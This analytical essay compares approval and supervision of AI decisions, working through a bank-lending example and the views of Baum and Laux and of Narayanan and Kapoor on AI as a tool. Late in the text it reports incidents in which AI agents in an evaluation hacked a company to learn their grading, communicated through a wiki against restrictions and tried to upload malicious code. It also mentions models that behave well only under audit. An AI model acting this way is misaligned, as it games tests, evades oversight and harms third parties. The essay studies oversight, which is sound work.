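# Human-on-the-loop and human-in-the-loop oversight of AI decisions, and the view of AI as a tool

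## Three places for a person in an automated decision

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight are two ways of keeping a person involved when an AI system makes or proposes decisions. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect unless a person contributes to it, for example by approving it. With a human on the loop, the system decides and acts by default, but a person can stop, change or override it. A human is off the loop, or out of the loop, when no person can affect individual decisions while the system runs. "Approval" and "supervision" are plainer names for in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight, respectively.

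The loop is the cycle in which a machine observes its situation, picks an action, carries it out and observes again. Engineers who controlled machines remotely developed the ideas behind these terms, armed forces adopted the terms, and European AI policy now uses them. The terms have acquired some conflicting meanings, so it helps to begin with one system and change only the person's place in it.

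### One loan system, run three ways

Suppose a bank uses software to assess loan applications. The software estimates each applicant's chance of default from their income, credit history and reason for borrowing, then recommends approving or rejecting the loan. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses a similar system as one of its worked cases. The bank can choose between very different arrangements for what happens after the recommendation without changing the software.

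Under approval, the recommendation goes into a loan officer's queue, and the officer reads the file and records a decision. If the officer does nothing, the application stays pending, and the applicant receives neither the money nor a refusal letter.

Under supervision, the software makes the decision. Suppose the bank holds each loan for an hour before sending the money, and the officer can see the pending loans and cancel any of them. That hour is a veto window, a limited time in which a person can cancel an action that will otherwise go ahead.

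With no human role, the software decides and pays out the loan at once, whether or not the officer acts. People chose this software and may stop using it next year, but nobody can intervene in this particular application.

Approval and supervision differ in what happens when a bank officer does not respond. The officer can work hard or hardly at all under either.

Banks can also mix the arrangements. The software might settle the clear cases and pass the borderline ones to an officer, which is called escalation. The officer is then in the loop for the borderline applications, which wait for a person, and at most on the loop for the rest. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a similar design for clinical trials, in which software processes reports of non-serious side effects and flags the ones it cannot handle. They label the whole design human-on-the-loop, which seems wrong for the flagged reports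 because those stay unresolved until somebody deals with them.

In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) base the choice between these arrangements mostly on time. Approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a spacecraft's trajectory. Supervision suits cases where people may decide too slowly and don't need to approve each decision. Leaving the person out may be appropriate where regular contact with an operator is impossible.

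### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes the question about silence formal by defining "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" in terms of cause and effect. Baum and Laux think the words "in" and "on" are poor guides because they suggest that what matters is how close the person stands to the machine.

A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call such a person a gate. A person is on the loop if the process, left alone, always produces a decision, and the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override that decision or the process itself. Such a person is a switch. The bank's officer is a gate under approval and a switch under supervision.

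A person on the loop can intervene in more than the final output. Baum and Laux also count interventions on the AI system, the organisation around it, and another person who is in the loop or that person's tools. For example, a manager who notices that a loan officer approves files too quickly, and makes the officer slow down, is on the loop of a process in which the officer is in the loop.

Under Baum and Laux's definition, an officer who must sign off every loan is in the loop, even if the officer agrees with the software 999 times in 1,000 and spends two seconds on each file. People often argue about this case, but the definition settles it because a loan cannot take effect without the officer's click. The definition includes the word "effectively" because the software's recommendation alone does nothing to the applicant.

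A supervisor, by contrast, might study the same file for ten minutes, find nothing wrong and leave it alone, making no causal difference to the loan. Baum and Laux don't consider the effort wasted, because the supervisor would have vetoed a bad loan, and they think much of good oversight consists of this kind of watching. A supervisor who does cancel a loan is a necessary cause of that outcome, just as an approver would be, but an approver is necessary for every output and not only the ones they change.

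The test requires care about what counts as an output. A bank might treat an application as refused, and send the letter automatically, if its officer has not approved it within ten days. The officer is still a gate for granting loans but is a switch for refusals, because a refusal goes out unless the officer approves the application in time.

### The step from level 5 to level 6

Engineers have an older way of sorting these arrangements, by degree of automation. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a scale of levels of automation. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan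 and Verplank had never intended it to.

The familiar version of the scale has ten levels. At the bottom a person does everything without help, and at the top the computer acts and ignores the person. Baum and Laux draw attention to the step from level 5, where the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", to level 6, where it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". On the scale this is one more increase in machine authority, the same size as any other. Baum and Laux argue that it changes the kind of role the person has, from authorizing an action to stopping one that will otherwise go ahead.

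The step from level 5 to level 6 makes a large difference at the bank. If the officer falls ill on a day when the software favours 200 applications, the files wait for the officer's return at level 5, but at level 6 the bank makes all 200 loans without anyone reviewing them.

Baum and Laux offer their distinction as a complement to the scale, but neither accounts for how long the person has to decide. A veto window of half a second and one of a week are both level 6, and both make the person a switch, but only the week-long window gives the person time to read a file.

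### Live, after the fact, and in advance

Supervision comes in three kinds on Baum and Laux's account, depending on when the person acts.

In live supervision ("synchronous" in their terms), a person watches the system run and can change a decision before it takes effect. The officer at the screen with a veto is an example.

Supervision after the fact ("asynchronous") means reviewing daily logs or holding a weekly audit. Suppose the officer finds on Friday that the software has been refusing nearly all self-employed applicants. Those refusals have already gone out, but the officer can adjust the settings or have the software retrained to change next week's decisions.

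In anticipatory supervision, people set limits on what the system may do before it runs, and revise those limits from experience. The bank might bar the software from lending above a certain sum, so that nobody needs to be watching when a large application arrives.

The classification depends on whether the person can still intervene before the decision takes effect, not on how much time passes. Baum and Laux therefore class a system that releases its decisions only after a batch review as live supervision with a delay. But the reviewer is a switch only if the batch goes out on schedule whether or not anyone has reviewed it. If the batch cannot go out until somebody has reviewed it, the reviewer is a gate by their own definition.

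Every design choice limits what a system will later do, so if all limits set in advance counted as supervision, the word would cover the whole of engineering. To avoid this, Baum and Laux set three conditions, which depend on a distinction between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The limits must apply to a system that the provider has already put into service. They must concern a particular use, such as one bank's lending, rather than the system's behaviour in general. And people must be able to inspect the results and revise the limits, because a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design rather than supervision.

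Even so, this stretches the ordinary sense of "on the loop". Hobbs and Li describe a system as out of the loop when it acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance from an operator. Baum and Laux could class much the same system as supervised, provided somebody can revise the guidance. The two descriptions are compatible because a person controls the system's rules but not its individual decisions.

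Baum and Laux expect limits set in advance to matter most for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. Such systems may take too many actions, too quickly and opaquely, for anyone to check each one, but rules about what they are allowed to do could still constrain them. Their argument is conceptual, with no measurements to support it.

### One driver, several roles

These definitions apply to a particular decision process, and a complex machine runs many at once. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a self-driving car. The car needs the driver to set or change its destination and to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for both. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct. But if the driver can adjust how sensitive the brakes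 are, perhaps within a legal range, the driver supervises the braking through limits set in advance.

So whether the car has a human in the loop depends on which decision you mean. The same is true of the bank, where an officer might approve mortgages but only supervise automated decisions about credit cards.

Holding several roles has a cost. Someone who must act for a process to run is a working part of it, and Baum and Laux worry that such a person will lack the distance to judge it. They suggest adding an independent reviewer higher up who looks at patterns across many decisions, or building the software so that it shows where the approver's judgment departs from an independent benchmark. They also reserve the term "human overseer" for a supervisor with systematic preparation and a real ability to reduce risk. A switch whom nobody has trained is still a switch, but not an overseer. (What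 statutes require of overseers is a further matter.)

A person's place in the loop also doesn't show whose judgment the person is using. A judge who receives a score for the risk of reoffending is in the loop, and can weigh the score against the case file and reach an independent view. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display is also in the loop, but could not form the same judgment without the display. Baum and Laux find a harder case in intensive care, where a clinician supervises a warning system and, after long use, has come to identify danger the same way the system's models do. The clinician can override an alert, but may no longer be much of an independent check on the system.

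### Where the words came from

Sheridan and Verplank worked on supervisory control, in which a machine with its own sensors and computer does short stretches of work by itself while a person monitors it and occasionally takes control or reprograms it. A chapter from the National Academies explains that the name comes from an analogy with a human supervisor who directs and monitors a subordinate. It also notes that many remote robots can be supervised from one command station, which is a large part of the appeal.

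In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker of the US Air Force says that having a pilot fly each drone from the ground "can't happen in the future". He wants one person "on the loop", in charge of a fleet of small aircraft that largely operate by themselves. A human would still decide on airstrikes. In Baum and Laux's terms, Baker's pilot would act as a switch while overseeing the flying and as a gate when deciding on a strike.

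The three-way division reached a wider public through *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report sorts robotic weapons into those that select targets and fire only on a human command, those that do both on their own but can be overridden by an operator, and those that need no human input. It also quotes an Air Force plan in which humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions as machines carried them out.

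Real weapons can be hard to place in these categories. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, only recommends a response. Its operator is a gate, but has a moment at most to order the shot or withhold it. Accounts differ on the American C-RAM, a gun that destroys incoming rockets and mortar rounds. One US Army publication describes an operator who certifies the target, which sounds like approval, while the military analyst Peter W. Singer describes an operator with half a second to veto. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot could not fire without a human command when Human Rights Watch described it, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode, so changing a setting could remove the gate.

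Human Rights Watch dealt with the half-second problem by counting a weapon as fully autonomous, whatever its label, if human supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive includes human-supervised weapons in its category of "autonomous weapon system," as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review. Baum and Laux are closer to Human Rights Watch in their treatment of the car's brakes, since they too deny that a person is a live supervisor of something that happens too fast to correct.

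Civilian policy added a further term, "human-in-command". An expert group advising the European Commission published draft ethics guidelines for AI in December 2018 and delivered a revised version in March 2019 after a public consultation, according to the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human agency and oversight. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* gives the three approaches that can achieve this requirement: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

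Kandikatla and Radeljić describe human-in-command as ultimate human authority over a system and its objectives, including when and how to use it. A bank's directors could hold this authority whether their officers approve loans, supervise them or have no part in them. Kandikatla and Radeljić blur the distinction between authority over the system and a role in individual decisions when they classify their own loan example as human-in-command. Their loan officer mainly approves or overrides each recommendation, and elsewhere in the paper they say that credit approvals typically call for a human in the loop.

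Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" in another sense, as Baum and Laux note. In active learning, a system picks the training examples it is least certain about and asks a person, the human in the loop, to label them. This person helps shape the model but does not approve any of its later decisions. A lender could therefore truthfully say it has humans in the loop even if people only labelled old loan files.

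Most of this vocabulary assumes that the person is in charge and the machine is a tool. Hobbs and Li state this assumption explicitly. They argue that crediting AI with qualities such as ethical behaviour sets unrealistic expectations, and that it may be practically impossible to design a safe or ethical AI, but that people can use AI safely and ethically.

The tool view is that AI is an instrument people can and should keep under their control, not an agent in its own right. Many who hold this view prefer supervision, mainly because approving every decision takes up the time that automation should save. But someone can hold the same view and want a person to approve every decision, and in some settings there is a case for leaving the person out.

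## Why many who see AI as a tool prefer supervision

In "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an influential case for supervising AI instead of approving everything it does. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed economies over decades as people and organisations worked out how to use them. They see AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough.

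Narayanan and Kapoor do not use the label "on the loop", but much of the auditing, monitoring and human control they write about is supervision by Baum and Laux's definition. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis, so their argument doesn't extend to drones and air defences, from which many of the debate's terms come. They present the essay as a statement of a worldview and don't answer critics point by point, so some steps of the argument are rather short.

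### The trouble with approving everything

The argument starts from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. People who fear losing control of AI tend to assume that more capable systems will inevitably gain more power, so they put their hopes in alignment, or getting a system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep growing, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring much power. For example, a lending model might assess credit very well and still be unable to move money, because the bank never connected it to the payment system.

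One way to control what an AI system can do to the world is to have a person review and approve every decision or action. Narayanan and Kapoor call this arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and describe it as an extreme model of oversight, one of several. They argue that in most scenarios it greatly reduces the benefits of automation, and then either the approver becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe product wins the market.

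The bank from the earlier example could face either outcome. The software assesses an application in a second, but the officer needs twenty minutes to read the file, so the bank lends at the officer's pace. Managers might press the officers to go faster until they click "approve" without reading. Or the bank might insist on careful reading and lose customers to a lender that answers at once.

Part of the argument is that approvers rubber-stamp decisions because of automation bias as well as time pressure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and an approver can easily develop it after seeing hundreds of good suggestions in a row.

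The argument about competition fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason that companies keep people in control, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. If customers and regulators punish carelessness in this way, a company that approves decisions carefully should sometimes outcompete less careful rivals.

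When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds do, and the market did little to make social media companies careful. Lending seems closer to social media, because a bank may wrongly refuse applicants who never find out about the mistake. Careful approval is most likely to lose to a cheaper rival where errors are hard to see.

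Regulators can also remove the rival's advantage by requiring the same checks of everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that regulation ended races to the bottom in industries such as meatpacking and steamboats. But the officers would still lose their twenty minutes. The time lost is therefore the stronger reason to avoid approving everything, and it depends on how many decisions there are and how long each takes to check. It may hardly matter for the spacecraft trajectories that Hobbs and Li discuss, where there are long gaps between decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor do leave approval a role, though they call it very limited.

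### Between approval and trust

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the opposite extreme from having people approve everything, which is to leave safety decisions to the model and rely on its training. This is partly because a model often lacks the context needed to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model has no information to distinguish them. They favour the many controls between these extremes, most of which engineers already use on other systems.

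Auditing assesses how well a system meets its stated goals, before deployment, at intervals afterwards, or both. A bank could run its software on old applications whose outcomes it knows, then examine a sample of new decisions every quarter. Auditing well is hard, as a case elsewhere in the essay shows. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The old records contained that information, but it wasn't available when a prediction would have been useful.

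Monitoring tracks the system as it runs and alerts a person when it behaves unexpectedly. The bank might set an alarm for any day when the refusal rate doubles. The officer could then investigate without having read the hundreds of ordinary files that came earlier.

Other controls come from system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, for example by holding all applications when the credit records fail to load. A circuit breaker stops operations automatically when they cross a threshold, such as a set total for the day's lending. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed automated trading probably played a part. Redundancy provides spares of critical components.

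Least privilege, a principle from cybersecurity, gives each person or program only the access its work requires. The lending software might be able to read credit files but not raise its own lending limit. This restricts the damage from unforeseen errors. It also conflicts with relying on the model's judgment, because a model meant to work out a user's intentions needs to see a lot of the user's private data.

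People can correct a reversible action after it has taken effect. The bank could issue an offer that it may withdraw within three days, which is much easier to undo than a payment the customer has already spent. This gives a supervisor more time without slowing the software down.

The list also includes escalation, as with the bank's borderline applications, for cases that are risky or that leave the system uncertain. Escalation works only if the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) treats this ability as one of four parts of reliability, along with giving consistent results, coping with small changes in the environment, and failing in ways that people can recover from. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that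 accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The ability that the bank's escalation depends on may therefore have improved slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list newer ideas from AI safety research, such as language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, and simple, dependable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. Formal verification, in which a computer checks mathematically that code meets its specification, is an older technique that programmers now apply to code written by AI.

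Monitoring matches what Baum and Laux call live supervision, periodic audits match supervision after the fact, and least privilege and circuit breakers match limits set in advance. But some items on the list, such as fail-safes, redundancy and AI judges, need no person while the system runs, so a bank could install all three and still have no human on the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing for many layers of control, of which human supervision is only one.

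Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on AI agents, criticises OpenAI for suggesting that a human in the loop is enough for oversight. Users can oversee an agent only if its builders deliberately give them workable ways to do so, and the primer treats failure as an ordinary part of how agents behave. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it distinguishes approval from oversight, but it is less optimistic about how easily good oversight will come.

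Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the law could discourage such work. If a rule only distinguishes fully automated decisions from all others, a bank with excellent monitoring carries the same legal burden as a bank with none. The cheapest way to comply might then be to hire someone to click "approve".

### Does supervision follow from the tool view?

This preference rests on the premise that machines have no purposes of their own. In an essay for the Internet Governance Project, Milton Mueller argues that machines do not have values, so people must tell them what to value and how much. A guided missile, for example, homes in on the target its user designated. The physicist Max Tegmark asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks. Mueller replies that people decide which tasks AI performs.

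Seeing AI as a tool seems to lead easily to supervision. If a machine has no purposes, then controlling it means setting its task, limiting what it can do and answering for the results, as people do with other machinery. A factory owner chooses what a press stamps, fits a guard and an emergency stop, and is liable if it crushes someone's hand, but doesn't approve every stroke. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that factory work already consists largely of monitoring assembly lines, programming robots, checking quality and responding to breakdowns. They expect a growing share of all jobs to involve controlling AI in similar ways and specifying exactly what it should do.

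Seeing AI as a tool doesn't settle whether a person should approve each decision or supervise the system as it runs. Thermostats and rifles both lack purposes of their own, but a thermostat runs all winter by itself, while a rifle fires only when someone pulls the trigger. Narayanan compares future office workers to crane operators, who leave the heavy lifting to the machine and stay in control. But a crane lifts nothing until its operator moves the levers, so in Baum and Laux's terms the operator is a gate. His other comparison, to ship crews whose work shifted from rowing to steering when engines replaced oars, suits supervision better.

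The choice between approving each AI decision and supervising the system depends on factors such as how much harm a mistake could do, how quickly, and whether anyone could undo it. Seeing AI as a tool doesn't settle these questions. People can also prefer supervision without seeing AI as a tool, just as managers regard their employees as agents with their own purposes but don't approve every email they send.

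Mueller describes weapons that people program with a "target profile" and that then search for a match and kill without an operator making the final decision. He considers this a serious problem because such weapons make indiscriminate killing easier. But he insists that they don't eliminate human control or responsibility, since people built the machine, wrote the profile and sent it out. Even if he is right about who deserves the blame, nobody can stop the next shot. These weapons therefore fully satisfy Mueller's premise while leaving the person out of the loop in the sense that matters for oversight.

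The tool view also supports supervision in a less obvious way, by giving people reason to trust samples of the software's decisions. Suppose a bank audits 200 of its 20,000 decisions. Those 200 are a good guide to the rest if the software makes the same kinds of error whether or not anyone is checking, but a poor one if it behaves well only when it detects an audit. This matters more for supervision than for approval, because a supervisor lets most actions through based on monitoring, while an approver can refuse any action they distrust.

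Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an important engineering problem that developers should work on before and after release. People who examine a system have advantages, such as being able to inspect its internals, and better AI also helps to detect deception. They add that organisations normally give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable at less critical tasks. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be given consequential work.

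Events in 2026 made this reply still harder to defend. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

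One can describe all this without crediting the agents with purposes of their own. People gave them a task and set limits, and the agents got around the limits to pursue the task. So even if Mueller is right about motives, a supervisor could still face software that defeats the controls. Kapoor and Narayanan present their view of the incidents as a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which has largely treated them as a crisis for alignment. The immediate lesson for supervision is that somebody needs to test whether the limits hold, not just write them down.

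### Other views within the tool camp

Some people who insist that AI is a tool care more about the officer's standing than about the officer's twenty minutes. In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, distinguishes three ways of framing AI.

In the competitor framing, AI is a rival that will displace people. Margaryan places the historian Yuval Harari here because he says that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". In the collaborator framing, AI is a partner, with the human still in the loop. Margaryan defends the tool framing, in which the person is "at the helm" and uses AI to pursue goals they have chosen. In her account, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct, which current machines can't do.

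Margaryan objects to talk of humans in the loop because it is tied to the idea of collaboration, which she thinks wrongly treats people and machines as equals. Real collaborators need a similar status, including the capacity for moral responsibility. She also thinks the person in the loop can become part of the machine. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider imagined that people would set the goals while computers did the routine work, but she notes that even he admitted humans might stay in the loop more to serve the machines than to be served by them.

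This objection could apply to supervisors too. An officer who spends the day watching a screen of automated loans, waiting for an alarm, may be as much a cog as one who clicks "approve". Margaryan doesn't specify which decisions a person at the helm should approve, or what should happen to the rest. She is clear about who should choose the ends, but a bank could meet that requirement whether its officers approve loans or supervise the system that does.

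Narayanan's language might bother Margaryan, since he calls AI a "collaboration technology" and distinguishes agents that work with people from agents that replace them. But both worry about dependence. Margaryan warns against becoming dependent on AI tools and the logic built into them. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and then lose what little skill they had. He tries to master a task before bringing in AI, and to avoid treating agents as black boxes. Supervisors have particular reason to follow this advice, because they need skill in the task to judge when to intervene, and automation makes that skill easy to lose.

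Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, also rejects the language of partnership. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, cites him among critics who fear that treating AI as a teammate could make people lose oversight and control. Sheridan and Verplank's single scale suggests a trade-off between human control and computer automation. Shneiderman's 2020 framework puts the two on separate scales, so a design can score high on both. A phone camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure automatically but lets its owner frame the picture, adjust the settings and delete the result.

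Shneiderman's idea helps the case for supervision by showing that more automation need not mean less control. A bank could automate more of its lending and at the same time give officers better displays, adjustable limits and a way to withdraw offers. But the idea is not an argument against requiring a person to approve each decision. A phone camera takes no picture until somebody presses the button, so its owner is in the loop for every photograph. Unlike approving most loan files, pressing the button takes a fraction of a second, and the owner already knows what they want.

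Xu takes a middle position, treating AI as a tool and possibly also a collaborator, provided that humans keep leadership and ultimate authority. He takes this view because AI systems, unlike older software, can learn, produce uncertain results and start actions without a command. A person could accept all these differences and still want the system under human control, so whether AI is called a tool matters less for oversight than it first appears.

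### If AI outperforms the people who use it

The case for supervision would be weakened most if AI became much better than people at the work they supervise, even when those people have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the case depends on this not happening. They say that control is much more tractable if AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI.

In chess, machines are so much stronger than people that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the computer. Most interventions by a supervisor in that position would make the results worse, and an employer who noticed would tell them to stop intervening. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks resemble chess, because few reward sheer speed of calculation. Where speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and people control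 the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Critics see no reason for such limits. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole disagreement is about whether AI can do everything a person can do, but better, and has yet to hear a reason why it couldn't, even when the task is managing other AIs. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing almost any task, then train a model on the recordings. If that works for supervisors' tasks too, supervision could also be automated. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, though she thinks the policy conclusions may still be correct.

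The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the prediction about forecasting, arguing that human abilities evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say that human ability depends much more on tools and training than on biology, and that AI is one of those tools, so the people who use it improve as it improves.

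That answers Alexander's point about evolution, but it doesn't show that the person adds anything. Chess players can use the best chess programs and still add almost nothing to them. To justify a human supervisor on grounds of performance, Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that people with AI beat AI alone, and the evidence for that has to come from particular tasks.

Their strongest evidence is about reliability. Narayanan explains that an agent with a 70% success rate may handle the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, or it may fail unpredictably on any task. A company can deploy the first kind of agent on the tasks it handles correctly, but the second is nearly useless without a person to check it. Benchmarks usually give both the same score. He argues that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running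 without people. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's annotated list of essays, also records an August 2026 finding that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The finding comes from two case studies, and they call it early evidence.

Both findings support human involvement today, but they describe weaknesses that developers are trying to fix. Narayanan's view of creativity shows how quickly such judgments can become outdated. In July 2026 he said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. AI systems have since proved several famous mathematical conjectures. But he also expected AI to keep improving at tasks whose results people can verify, and a proof is the clearest example. Nobody can verify a lending decision this way, because the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The proofs therefore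 weaken his claim about creativity more than they weaken the case for supervising loan decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that better models can't remove limits that lie outside the models. A system that redesigns itself still can't shorten a clinical trial or give itself legal authority to lend, so they doubt that self-improving AI would quickly lead to superintelligence. But they concede in a footnote to the AI as Normal Technology guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if such self-improvement arrives. Narayanan made a similar reservation in his keynote, defending the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity. He was still making the general case in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

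The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with the essay that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption by organisations doesn't hold attackers back. They want to strengthen defences across society, for example by finding weaknesses in hospital computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA, rather than restrict what AI companies release. Supervision does little to stop such attacks, because a bank that supervises its own software still has no control over the software a criminal uses.

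The keynote also shows that much of the position is a recommendation. Narayanan describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act alone, and he wants people to make sure they win it. He says a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned. Improvements in AI wouldn't disprove this view, because it is about how people ought to live, but they could make it expensive to follow. The argument against approval was that the safer arrangement loses when it costs too much, and the same would apply to supervision if unsupervised AI became cheaper and more accurate than supervised AI. Narayanan expects that keeping people in charge will be hard and will take policy and politics.

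## The workload argument in numbers

A simple formula turns the time that approval takes into a number of staff:

*people needed = decisions per day × minutes per review ÷ working minutes per person*

Under supervision, people look only at the cases that an alarm flags, plus a random sample that they check to find out what the alarm misses:

*people needed = (flagged cases × minutes per flagged case + sampled cases × minutes per sampled case) ÷ working minutes per person*

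Flagged cases usually take longer, because they tend to be the odd ones and the reviewer comes to them cold.

Engineers who build oversight tools start from the same premise. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) say that continuous human involvement would "negate the efficiency gains of automation". Their software brings in a person only under certain conditions, such as a large sum of money, low confidence, or an unfamiliar case. They call this human-in-the-loop, though it is a form of escalation.

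### A bank with 12,000 decisions a day

Say the bank now makes 12,000 lending decisions a day and the software gets 1% of them wrong. Every figure in this example is invented to make the arithmetic easy.

If officers spend three minutes approving each decision, the reviews take 600 hours a day, which would occupy 75 people working eight-hour days. But the officer described earlier needed twenty minutes to read a file, and at that pace the bank would need 500 people.

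Under supervision, the software flags 2% of decisions, or 240, and an officer spends ten minutes on each, which takes 40 hours. Officers also check a random 1%, or 120, at three minutes each, which adds six hours. The total is 46 hours, which requires about six people.

The software makes 120 errors a day. If approvers catch 60% of them, they stop 72. If the alarm flags 70% of the errors and supervisors recognise 80% of those, they stop 67. Approval therefore stops about five more errors a day for its extra 554 hours of work. That is about 115 hours for each additional error stopped, or nearly three working weeks for one officer.

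Supervision's apparently decisive advantage in this calculation depends heavily on the catch rates, which researchers have measured in only some settings. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption | Errors approval stops | Errors supervision stops | Extra hours per extra error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 72 | 67 | 115 |
| Approvers catch 90% | 108 | 67 | 14 |
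| Alarm flags only 30% of errors | 72 | 29 | 13 |
| Approvers catch 50% | 60 | 67 | Approval stops fewer |

The workload argument's claim that supervision takes far fewer people holds under almost any assumptions. Its other claim, that the bank loses little by relying on supervision, holds only if the alarm is good or the approvers also perform poorly.

The random sample catches hardly any errors itself, but it helps show how many the alarm misses. If the alarm flags 70% of errors, it misses 36 a day, and the sample should turn up about eight of them in a month of 22 working days. If the alarm flags only 30%, it misses 84 a day, and the sample should turn up about 19. Telling these cases apart takes only six hours a day, although the method works only for errors that a careful reader can recognise from the file.

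Approvers can also add errors by reversing correct decisions. The software gets 11,880 decisions right each day. If approvers reverse 1% of those, they create about 119 new errors, which is more than the 72 they remove. Supervisors review fewer than 300 correct decisions a day, so the same reversal rate would add about three errors.

### When approval is worth the cost

The example leads to a break-even rule: approve when the harm avoided per extra error stopped exceeds the labour cost of stopping it. In symbols that a bank manager could use:

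*harm per error > hourly labour cost × extra hours ÷ extra errors stopped*

If labour costs a hypothetical $40 an hour, stopping one more error costs about $4,600 with the original catch rates, but only about $540 if approvers catch 90%. A bank shouldn't pay $4,600 to prevent a $1,000 credit card loss, but it might to prevent a bad mortgage. If 300 of the 12,000 decisions concern mortgages, officers can review all of those for approval in 15 hours a day, which takes two people, and supervise the rest.

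If approvers catch less than 56% of errors, approval isn't justified on these grounds, however harmful the errors are, because supervision catches 56% (80% of 70%) and takes less work. The assumed rate for approvers in the example was 60%, only four percentage points higher, and a few tired officers could eliminate that difference.

Better software also makes approval harder to justify. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the officers still need 600 hours to review everything, but there are only 12 errors to find. If the catch rates and the number of flags stay the same, each extra error stopped takes more than 1,100 hours. The remaining errors would have to be about ten times as harmful for approval to be as worthwhile as before.

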